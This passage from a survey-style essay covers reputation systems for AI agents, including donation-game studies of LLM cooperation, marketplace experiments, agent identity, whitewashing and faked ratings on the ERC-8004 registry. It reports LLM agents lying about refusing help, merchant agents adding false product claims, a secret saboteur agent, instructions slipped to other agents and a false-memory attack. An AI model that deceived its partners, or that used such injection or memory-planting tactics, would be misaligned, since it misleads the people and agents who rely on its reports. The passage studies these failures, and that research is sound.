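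Surprisingly, refusing to use low-rated agents can make bad agents harder to detect. Chard and colleagues measured detection of agents that always gave wrong answers with F1, which is close to 1 only if a system catches most of these agents and wrongly flags few others. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they picked them in proportion to their scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to use any agent with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2, because low-rated agents then received no work and so never got the further ratings needed to identify them with confidence.

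F1 doesn't measure how many tasks the bad agents spoiled, and a strict filter may still protect users by keeping work away from those agents. But the record no longer distinguishes a bad agent from an unlucky one. EigenTrust gave newcomers a chance by sending 10% of downloads to computers with no standing. An agent marketplace could give low-rated agents occasional small jobs, much as the invoice firm could keep using its agent by capping payments.

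Cairn also lets an agent search for tools and data sources by describing a task. Chard and colleagues tested this on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, using the tasks in the ratings as search queries. The tool or source that the rater had used came first in 36% of searches and among the top five in 65%. When it had mostly bad ratings, it reached the top five in only 34% of searches, because descriptions of failures resemble a task description less than descriptions of successes do. An agent that searches by task is therefore likely to miss bad ratings, and shouldn't take their absence as a sign of safety.

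The largest test used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers took the 5,000 most active commenters and had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate about three comments by each. Of these agents, 73% averaged above 0.65 and 10% averaged below 0.35. The model also flagged 18 attempts to slip instructions to other agents.

Karma, Moltbook's own measure of standing, was unrelated to the judge's ratings. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Median karma was 117 in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated group. If the judge's ratings were accurate, an agent choosing partners by karma would do no better than one choosing at random.

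A second language model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with Gemma's. The ratings therefore look consistent, but two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement with people or with later conduct would be. Both models also had only comments to judge. Low-rated agents scored 0.73 for good faith and 0.23 for quality of reasoning, and the judge most often criticised them for low effort and self-promotion. The ratings may therefore be better at identifying agents that write poor comments than agents that would betray someone's trust.

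## Do AI agents behave better when their reputation is at stake?

Reputation deters bad conduct only if an agent acts differently because others will hear about what it does. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (ICML, 2026) by having LLM agents play the donation game with and without gossip. They call their system ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

### How ALIGN works

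Nine agents take turns as donor and recipient. A donor that helps loses 1, and the recipient gains 5. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly. Only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, but in the version with gossip, the recipient then posts a message about it that every agent can read.

Each agent has two modules that use its language model. The gossip module chooses a tone for the message (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes up to 150 words. The action module reads the public messages and the agent's own notes on earlier rounds, then decides whether to help. The tones let a recipient pass judgement as well as report a fact. Sending a harsh message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, unlike the punishments that Ohtsuki and colleagues found seldom worthwhile.

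The prompt tells every agent that it cares only about its own payoff and plans ahead. It doesn't tell the agent to cooperate or keep track of reputations, though it warns donors that the recipient's message will be permanent and visible to everyone. ALIGN therefore tests whether agents with selfish instructions behave better when others can hear about their conduct. It can't show how selfish the models would be without those instructions.

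### When cooperation pays

Zhu and colleagues first work out what a purely selfish agent should do. If everyone knows which round is the last, a donor in that round gains nothing from a good reputation, so it refuses to give. Since donors will refuse in the last round whatever happened before, a good reputation has no value in the second-last round either, and donors refuse then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, with or without gossip.

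Donors also refuse in a game with no known end if nobody reports what they do, because future partners can't respond to something they never hear about. With public reports, cooperation can pay. Let γ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one point received in the next round. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose agents help anyone with a clean record and never help someone whom a recipient has reported for refusing. An agent that always helps pays c as a donor, receives b in the next round as a recipient, and so on, which is worth

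−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses saves c now but gets no help later, so its total is 0. Helping is therefore at least as good when

γ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 0.2. Helping is worth 2 points if γ is 0.5, but loses about half a point if γ is 0.1. In Nowak's condition, the same ratio was the share of partners who had to know an agent's reputation. Here everyone can read the reports, and the ratio sets how much the agent must value its future.

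This result shows that selfish agents can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they will. A recipient has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. And if all the other agents refuse to help regardless of the reports, an agent that helps only loses points.

The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring, because donors who refuse to help known cheats ruin their own records. The simple standing rule would fix this without changing the threshold.

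### What the models did

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. They class four as chat models, which answer directly, and four as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last column.

| Model | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known end, gossip | No known end, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
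|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off (chat) | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 (reasoning) | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

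The games with no known end stopped after 36 rounds, like the others, and each agent was the donor only four times. The games differed in what the prompt told the agents about the future.

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models. Six of them never cooperated without gossip but cooperated at least 69% of the time with it. The results for Gemini and Qwen varied a lot between runs, so their averages are rough.

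Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. The claim about reasoning models holds up fairly well. When the agents knew when the game would end, none of the reasoning models cooperated more than 2% of the time. The exception to the claim is Kimi-K2, which helped in about half of its decisions when γ was 0.1, too low to make helping worthwhile.

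The second half is weaker, because two of the four chat models never cooperated when the end was known. Most of the excess cooperation came from GPT-4o mini, which helped almost everyone as soon as there was gossip. Llama's behaviour fits neither description. It helped 94% of the time at a γ of 0.99, 1% at 0.5, and 24% at 0.1, although helping can be in its interest only at the first two values.

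The cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues ran with its thinking mode on and off. The two versions behaved almost identically in the first three columns. They differed only when the future counted for little, and there the version without thinking still helped 27% of the time. Reasoning seems to have made this model slightly more sensitive to incentives.

The wording of the gossip also mattered. In another test, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the prompt didn't explain that 1 meant approval, and several models still cooperated less when it did.

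Cooperation survived even though some recipients posted false reports, praising a donor who had refused to help or condemning one who had helped. When donors could post their own accounts of what they had done, cooperation fell to 22% with Kimi-K2, 15% with Llama and 0% with Qwen, but stayed above 70% with the other five models. Many donors in the three groups where it fell refused to help but claimed they had. One Qwen agent reasoned that lying was safe in the first round because nobody had a track record yet.

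### Which kind of agent is better to rely on?

An agent that cooperates even when it gains nothing is not necessarily the safer choice. GPT-4o mini did so in the donation game but did badly in a simulated market that Zhu and colleagues also tested. In the market, six sellers dealt with six buyers, and a seller could save 1 point by supplying low-quality goods. In one version, buyers posted public reviews. Even with reviews, sellers running on GPT-4o mini supplied high quality only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on did so 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them. GPT-4o mini's generosity as a donor therefore did not come from a general disposition to act well, and it may only reflect a poor grasp of the donation game.

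An agent that follows incentives is easier to plan for. The invoice firm could expect it to work carefully as long as the firm's reports reach other clients and the agent stands to win more work. The firm would also know when to worry, such as in the last month of a contract or on jobs whose results nobody checks. A trustworthy agent would be better because it would behave well in those cases too, but none of the eight models did so consistently. For now, incentive-following agents help people who can arrange honest reports and repeat business but are a risk to people who can't.

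### Other experiments with LLM agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment with models that their makers have since replaced. Twelve agents each wrote a strategy and then played 12 rounds of a donation game, in which donors could see how recipients had recently behaved. The six richest agents survived, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those running on GPT-4o grew less trusting. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash fell in between. Agents on all three models could see the same kind of information about their partners, so making reputations visible wasn't enough to produce cooperation.

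In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which 20 agents track one another's reputations. In one scenario, RepuNet raised cooperation from 9% to 93% with GPT-4o mini, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus, and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet's population included altruistic agents from the start, which may make cooperation easier to establish.

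Without a reputation system, GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate varied widely with the set-up. It cooperated 9% of the time in Ren and colleagues' scenario, 36% in ALIGN's donation game, and 91% when ALIGN's agents played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A company that wants to know how an agent will behave in its marketplace would have to test it there.

### Sellers that ignore their ratings

ALIGN prompts agents to reflect on how others will treat them later. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent's rating falls and it has to connect the drop to its own behaviour without being prompted. In a simulated marketplace, LLM merchants compete by writing product listings, and can win sales by falsely claiming that a product is organic or waterproof. Telling them to be honest had little effect. Across four models and six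 wordings of the instruction, between 43% and 93% of the claims the merchants added were false.

The marketplace can't check these claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues' system lowers a merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, by

strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

or not at all if the complaint rate is below 7.5%. The allowance protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. A merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with a reputation of 0, because buyers are assumed to check trusted merchants less and so to catch fewer of their lies.

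Honest merchants kept all their sales under this system, compared with 96% under a Beta score and 91% under a flat penalty with no allowance. The system also protected buyers from merchants who kept lying, because merchants with low ratings sold less. But the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They became more honest only when the software prompted them after each fall in their rating to consider why they might have lost reputation and sales. When the software also kept the resulting lesson in memory, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, merchants went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

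Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty, since the note never mentions lying. To control for the note's timing, they gave other merchants a neutral note at the same moments, and it had almost no effect. But they also report that merchants who saw the real note every round became more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording may therefore account for some of the improvement, and self-interest for less than they suggest.

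Merchants also kept making false claims when the prompt explained in every round that this would hurt their reputation and then their sales. They often wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still false. Marketplace operators can't assume that an agent will protect its reputation just because it discusses it sensibly.

### Knowing who the saboteur is

A reputation system also depends on agents acting on what they know about others. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tested this with five LLM agents that took part in 20 negotiations in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents privately rated how much they trusted one another.

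By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, but having these scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. A deal could survive only one vote against it, so the saboteur's predictable refusal meant that all four honest agents had to agree. Most failed negotiations fell one vote short because one honest agent held out for better terms and rejected an acceptable deal. That agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

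With instructions on how to use the scores, agents running Grok-4.1-Fast, one of the study's two main models, reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than agents without scores. To test whether the instructions had only produced better scores, the researchers gave Grok agents scores that others had formed without instructions. In the setting with only one especially tough negotiator, agents that also received the instructions still reached agreement 16.5 to 30.5 points more often than agents with the same scores alone. The instructions did not reliably help when the scores were all 0.5 or all random, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them. Gemini 2.5 Flash often judged the other agents more accurately than Grok did, but gained much less.

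This experiment provides little evidence about deterrence, because the scores were private and the saboteur had nothing to gain from a good score. But deterrence would be weaker wherever agents, like the ones here, failed to act on what they knew about one another.

### Programs that learn to value a good name

The agents in these experiments follow prompts, but a designer can also train agents to care about reputation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn it more reward. Smit and Santos rewarded each learning program only for its own payoff, so a good reputation was useful only for the help it brought.

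*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) describes programs designed to value reputation for its own sake. The programs played Clean Up, a game in which players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Groups of people playing the game cooperated well when they could recognise one another and track who had contributed, but not when everyone was anonymous. The same was true of the programs, which also learned to take turns cleaning.

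Kuipers similarly added a term for demonstrated trustworthiness to the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a program that values its reputation may only value being seen to contribute. In McKee and colleagues' river-cleaning experiment, cooperation broke down under anonymity. To be trustworthy, an agent would have to value the clean river whether or not anyone knew who had cleaned it.

### From games to people

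In ALIGN, every agent receives the public messages before it decides whether to help, but a person choosing an invoice agent may read three reviews, or none. The agents in these games also play for points that their prompts tell them to maximise, whereas a deployed agent's earnings usually go to its principal, and it may never see a customer's review. Yang and colleagues' merchants are closer to deployed agents, and they barely responded to a worse rating until a note drew their attention to it. A company that wants ratings to influence its agent should therefore feed complaints back to the agent and check whether its conduct changes.

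Simulated customers may also differ from real ones. When Yang and colleagues showed LLM buyers an honest listing and one padded with false claims, the buyers chose the padded one at least 80% of the time. Real people might be harder to fool, or might complain less often than the simulated customers do.

People may also give an agent less in return for a good reputation. Suppose people in a donation game helped an agent with a good record only 34% of the time, the rate at which Americans reciprocated an AI's trust in Karpus and colleagues' trust game. A good record would then bring the agent an average of 1.7 points each time it needed help, instead of 5. Helping would be worthwhile only if the discount factor were at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59, compared with 0.2 among agents that always reward a good record. The 34% comes from a different game, so the result is only illustrative, but an agent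 that follows incentives would need to be more certain of future interactions to behave well towards people like these.

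## Who bears the reputation when an AI agent can be copied, changed or replaced?

In the donation games, each agent kept one name and one underlying model throughout, but a commercial agent might change either. Suppose the invoice agent has handled 98 of its first 100 batches properly, which gives it a Beta score of 99/102, or 0.97. Its principal, the company that runs it and collects its fees, then switches to a cheaper model that handles only 80% of batches properly. The agent keeps its name, so it also keeps its score. If clients rate every batch and go on using the agent, the score takes about 72 more batches to fall to the small firm's threshold of 0.9. With a gain of 20 pounds from a good batch and a loss of 180 pounds from a bad one, the clients' total expected loss over those batches is 1,440 pounds.

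A marketplace that knew about the switch could count each old rating as a tenth of a rating. The score would then start at 0.9, and one early mistake would take it below the threshold.

### The case against giving agents reputations

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation can't govern agents built on language models. In their account, reputation works only if a party has a lasting identity, behaves in ways its past predicts, remembers consequences, can't easily abandon its name, and changes its conduct after a sanction. People more or less meet these conditions because each has a single body that persists, suffers and can't be copied. They compare an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states. That person's credit score would stay with the name even when the behaviour behind it changed.

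An agent's name identifies it only loosely, because its principal can replace its model, memory, prompts or tools and keep the name. But its reputation can still be useful to people who know about the change, just as a restaurant's reviews are still useful to diners who hear that it has a new chef. Designers can also aim for continuity, and *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent meant to preserve its memory, skills and obligations over months. However, whoever can give an agent a lasting memory can also replace that memory.

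Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's name cryptographically to its parts, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They admit it's unclear how small a change should count. An agent's memory may change with every conversation, so if every change counted, the agent would never build up a record. If only a new model counted, the agent's principal could make it careless by rewriting the prompt, without resetting its reputation.

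As for prediction, Hu and colleagues cite research in which telling a model to play a certain character made its output up to six times as toxic, and they point out that providers often update models without notice. A record can therefore go out of date, but it may still have been informative before the change. An agent that mishandles 2% of batches at random is predictable enough for Coleman's formula. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes ways to measure how stable an agent's identity is and how well it recovers from disturbances. Hu and colleagues cite an identifiability score of zero from this work as evidence for their view, but a poor score for some agents doesn't rule out stable ones, and a marketplace could use such tests to find them.

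The objection about memory is stronger. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been punished. The agent may write something contrite, but it loses the lesson once its context resets. Saving such lessons kept Yang and colleagues' merchants more honest, though, so an external memory can partly solve the problem. It can also be a weakness, since Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents 98.2% of the time.

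Hu and colleagues also doubt that sanctions can work on something that doesn't suffer, citing evidence that social exclusion activates a brain region involved in physical pain. But deterrence only requires an agent to respond to consequences, as the agents in ALIGN did when others could hear about their conduct. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly argue that an agent capable enough to work around obstacles will also adjust to legal penalties that obstruct its goals. This responsiveness can't be taken for granted, though, because most of Yang and colleagues' merchants needed a prompt before they responded to a falling score.

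Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents. That seems right for a marketplace where agents can freely take new names, be changed secretly and act for principals who can't be traced. But the claim is too broad, because a record can help predict an agent's conduct even if no penalty would deter it. Hu and colleagues also accept that RepuNet's reputation system worked, and they attribute its success to stable agents and lasting names.

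### Six possible bearers

A record could follow the deployed agent, with all its parts under one name, or it could follow the underlying model, the developer that trained it, or the principal. It could also follow a running instance, meaning one conversation or one run of a task, or a persona such as Claude, the character that Anthropic gives its models.

| Bearer | What its record helps predict | Whom a penalty could deter |
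|---|---|---|
| Model | Faults shared by all agents that run on it | Its developer, through lost sales |
| Running instance | The rest of the same conversation or task | The instance, if it still has something to lose before it ends |
| Named persona | Manner and habits of response | The company that owns the name |
| Deployed agent | Similar jobs, while its parts stay the same | The agent, if it responds to ratings, or else its principal |
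| Principal | How carefully it chooses, tests and supervises agents | The principal, if others can trace it |
| Developer | The general quality of its models, including new ones | The developer |

The persona is the least reliable bearer of reputation. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) hypothesises that when people call a piece of writing "so Claude", they are recognising a character that can appear in different systems, and that the same system can also change character. Another model can imitate Claude, and Claude can write differently when instructed to. The firm therefore can't tell from a familiar style which model is paying its invoices.

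After the invoice agent switches to the cheaper model, the best evidence of its accuracy is how that model has performed in other invoice agents, because the agent's own hundred batches mostly reflect a model it no longer uses. The principal's record may show whether it usually tests and announces such changes. Any penalty should also fall on the principal, since it chose the model. Blaming the developer would make sense only if it had misdescribed the model, and would also hurt everyone who uses the model well. The delegator therefore needs the model's record to predict the agent's work, and the principal's record to deter untested or unannounced changes.

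### What a cheat stands to lose

Let v be what an honest agent earns in each period, and let d be the discount factor, written γ in the account of ALIGN. If the agent stays honest, its earnings from now on are worth

v + dv + d²v + … = v/(1 − d).

Suppose the agent can cheat once for a gain of g instead of this period's earnings, and that everyone then finds out and nobody hires it again. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

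g ≤ v/(1 − d).

With v = 10 and d = 0.95, the limit is 10/0.05, or 200. An agent would do better to stay honest if it could steal 150, but not if it could steal 250. The agent's principal can make this calculation even if the agent doesn't.

Now suppose that a cheat can buy a fresh identity for K and that clients trust it at once. It gains g, pays K and earns v again from the next period. Its later earnings are the same whether it cheats or not, so they cancel out, and the condition becomes

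g ≤ v + K.

If K is 30, the limit falls from 200 to 40. Patience no longer helps, because d has dropped out of the formula.

Copying can make matters worse, because if a principal can copy a trusted agent along with its good record, K is close to zero and the limit falls to about 10. Yet a delegator has good reason to treat an exact copy as she would the original, because it has the same strengths and faults. One solution is for copies to share a record, so that misconduct by any of them counts against all. Suppose a principal runs five copies that each earn 10 a period, and all lose their clients after one cheats. A single copy would then have to gain more than 960 to make cheating worthwhile. But the principal could have all five cheat in the same period, and the limit would then be 200 each, as it was for one agent.

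Whether copies should share penalties depends on their goals, as Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, punishing only one is useless, so the law has to punish both. Copies that work for the same principal often share a goal in this way.

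The formulas so far take g as given. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out that a good reputation raises g, because clients entrust more money to an agent that has one. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 a period for a 1% fee, so it earns 10. At d = 0.95, a permanent loss of business costs it 200, but it could steal 1,000. Attracting twice as much business doubles both amounts, so success doesn't make the agent any safer. At this value of d, the fee has to be at least 5% of what the agent could steal before the prospect of future fees keeps it honest.

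### Why newcomers have to pay

Whitewashing means dropping a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. A community can discourage it by treating newcomers worse than members with good records. If new agents earn nothing for their first ten periods, a cheat who pays 30 for a new name also loses ten periods of income, and the limit rises from 40 to about 116. But honest newcomers lose the same income.

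In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the loss this causes. In their model, randomly matched players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. In every period, a fraction α of the players leave and are replaced by new ones.

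If players can't change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, and almost everyone behaves. But if new names are free, a player can profit from cheating and return as a stranger whom everyone treats well. Friedman and Resnick propose making newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Once a newcomer has a good record, she has something to lose by changing her name.

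When mistakes are rare and the population is large, the average payoff per period comes to

1 − α/(2 − α).

This is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period and 0.86 if a quarter do, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. For example, trusting newcomers except just after somebody has cheated would help little, because in a large population where people sometimes press the wrong key, somebody has almost always just cheated.

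Most cooperation survives when names are free, although newcomers bear the loss and Hu and colleagues write that this paper proves cooperation "collapses". The loss grows with turnover, so it could be large in a marketplace where companies launch and retire agents every week. Dues must also burden a cheat to work as a deterrent. Software can complete a hundred trivial jobs very quickly, so a waiting period may deter it better than a minimum number of jobs.

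### Identifiers and "know your agent" checks

When new names are easy to create, one party can also use many false identities to outvote honest raters, which is called a Sybil attack. Several proposals would therefore give agents official identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session, along with information for anyone who deals with that instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could carry safety certifications and help someone restrict the particular agent causing harm, though someone could steal the identifier.

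Supporters compare these identifiers to aircraft registration numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that an aircraft can't turn into a different aircraft overnight, and that its owner needs a new certificate after modifying it. An identifier that stayed the same when the invoice agent changed models would have hidden the problem. The identifier could instead include a hash of the model, a short code computed from the weights that changes if they do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash as only a partial identifier, because all agents from the same release share it. An agent therefore needs a unique name to distinguish it from others and a hash to reveal a change of model. Even then, a new prompt or tool could change the agent's behaviour without changing its name or hash.

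"Know your agent" checks, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, are meant to establish who is behind an agent. Gatta and colleagues use ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, to explain why a name alone doesn't establish this. The standard gives each agent a lasting entry in a public register and lets clients attach feedback, but it doesn't require a verified person or company behind the entry. Although the feedback is public and permanent, a cheat can register again under a new entry.

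If a marketplace checks who the principal is and keeps one record for all of that principal's agents, a new name no longer restores trust, and the limit in the earlier example returns from 40 to 200. This would also help with the invoice agent, because clients could hold an undisclosed switch against everything the principal sells.

Such checks reduce privacy, but the marketplace doesn't need to publish anyone's identity. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, limited to one per person in each marketplace. An intermediary confirms who the applicant is and signs her new identifier without seeing it, like someone signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Nobody can then link the identifier to her, but she can't get another for that marketplace. With AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, because a principal can make as many agents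 as it likes.

Few of these schemes have had a real test. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to judge whether agent identifiers would be effective or practical at scale.

### Fees and deposits

A marketplace can also charge for each new name. In the formula, an entry fee is part of K, so it raises the limit by its full amount. But the same fee matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine wealthy players to whom a fee matters a hundredth as much as it does to poor ones. In their game, a player gains 1 by cheating a cooperator, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. If players stay for ten periods on average, a poor player expects to gain only 10 from taking part, so she won't join.

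A refundable deposit is easier on honest principals because they get it back. If the marketplace keeps it when an agent cheats, a deposit of 100 raises the limit from 40 to 140. The deposit also works when the agent is indifferent to punishment, because the principal loses the money and so has a reason to test a cheaper model before switching to it.

But deposits become expensive when an agent handles large sums. The agent that handles 1,000 for a fee of 10 would need a deposit of 960 if its principal could buy a trusted new name for 30. At a discount factor of 0.95, tying up 960 without interest costs the principal 48 a period, almost five times the agent's fee. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits to reduce this cost. The alternatives are a higher fee, a lasting record for the principal, or a cap on how much the agent handles.

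Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit, unlike an entry fee, also requires someone to decide when an agent has cheated. A mistaken or corrupt judge could take an honest principal's money. The penalty should be smaller for an agent that misread one invoice than for one that stole.

### Making someone liable

Courts can impose penalties far larger than a lost deposit if they can find someone to pay. Suppose a principal that can buy a trusted new name for 30 also faces a 20% chance of having to pay 1,000 in damages. The expected penalty of 200 raises the limit from 40 to 240. If better identification doubled the chance to 40%, the limit would be 440.

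Arbel and colleagues call connecting an agent's acts to a human principal "thin" identification, which they think is necessary but insufficient. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even a principal who can be reached can't check every decision the agent makes, because the checking would cost more than the agent saves. They compare relying on thin identification alone to a legal system in which a shop is liable when an employee attacks someone, but the employee is not.

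Hu and colleagues expect the principal to become harder to reach over time. Most commercial services today have an identifiable company behind them. But when agents hire other agents, the person at the start of the chain may know little about what happened at the end. An abandoned agent that pays its own running costs may have no principal at all.

To penalise agents directly, the law would need what Arbel and colleagues call "thick" identification, which means telling apart the sets of goals that agents pursue. For this they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need the company's resources to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason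 to give the certificate only to agents that shared those goals. Companies that chose badly would run out of money, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with something to lose.

An A-corp would deal with half of the invoice problem. After a change of model, the company would have the same assets at stake as before, but its old record would be no better at predicting mistakes. The rest of the argument is a prediction about how AIs would organise themselves, and nobody has tested it in a working A-corp. An A-corp with an empty bank account would have little to lose in a lawsuit, so the law would probably have to require it to keep a minimum amount of capital, which would work like a deposit.

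Argentina's government has already proposed a more radical version of the idea. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), it sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

Others think a new legal person is the wrong remedy. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, she writes, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. Hu and colleagues similarly think corporate reputation works because shareholders lose money and executives can go to prison. On this view, an invoice agent's register entry should name a person who answers for the agent's payments, whichever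 model it runs on.

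## How can ratings be faked, and how often are they?

Knowing who answers for the invoice agent doesn't help the small firm decide whether to use it if the agent's ratings are false. Suppose the agent is mediocre, with four good ratings and six bad ones. Its Beta score is 5/12, or 0.42, below the firm's threshold of 0.9, but 58 false good ratings from its principal would raise it to 0.9. Slander takes fewer false ratings. An excellent agent with forty good ratings and no bad ones scores 0.98, and a rival can push it below the threshold with four false bad ratings, because at that threshold it takes nine good ratings to offset each bad one.

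Principals can also collude by praising one another's agents or giving the same competitor low ratings. This is harder to spot than self-praise, since each rating comes from a real party with its own history. In a Sybil attack, one person can post all 58 ratings under different names. Cairn's scores remained reliable in simulations only while dishonest raters were a clear minority, and a Sybil attacker can create enough fake raters to outnumber the honest ones.

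Real customers can distort a record too. Where buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer who complains may get a bad rating in return, so some unhappy buyers say nothing. eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers in 2008, largely for this reason. AI agents that rate each other by name could face the same retaliation, though a marketplace can reduce it by hiding both ratings until both are submitted.

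Even without lying, customers can make most ratings nearly useless by giving top marks to all but very bad service. Suppose a good agent gets five stars from 95% of its clients and a poor one gets them from 80%. If an agent is initially 50% likely to be good, then by Bayes' rule a five-star rating raises that probability to only 54%, while a lower rating cuts it to 20%.

### A public register of ratings

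Researchers can study faked ratings directly on ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, because every rating is public. The standard defines three registries. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that can point to a file describing the agent and its services. In the reputation registry, anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a number, along with tags for what it measures and a link to supporting evidence. A rater can withdraw a rating but can't erase it. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might rerun a job and lose a deposit if it reports the wrong result. Such checks would rely less on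 clients' opinions, but this registry wasn't yet running on the main networks when researchers examined the other two.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
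| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

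Evidence of an interaction here means the rater's linked file mentions a payment or a particular task. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating on Ethereum that has neither. The rating gives an agent 100 for "privacy", and its comment doesn't describe anything the agent did: "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments."

A missing receipt doesn't prove that the rater never used the agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked the raters' payments on Base, and found that only 6.2% of them had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there commonly accept. These raters posted 5.1% of the ratings. The check can't detect clients who paid some other way or used a free service. But 11,800 of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so raters couldn't have contacted them through the registry. Few of those agents' ratings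 seem likely to describe real work.

### What a shared first funder proves

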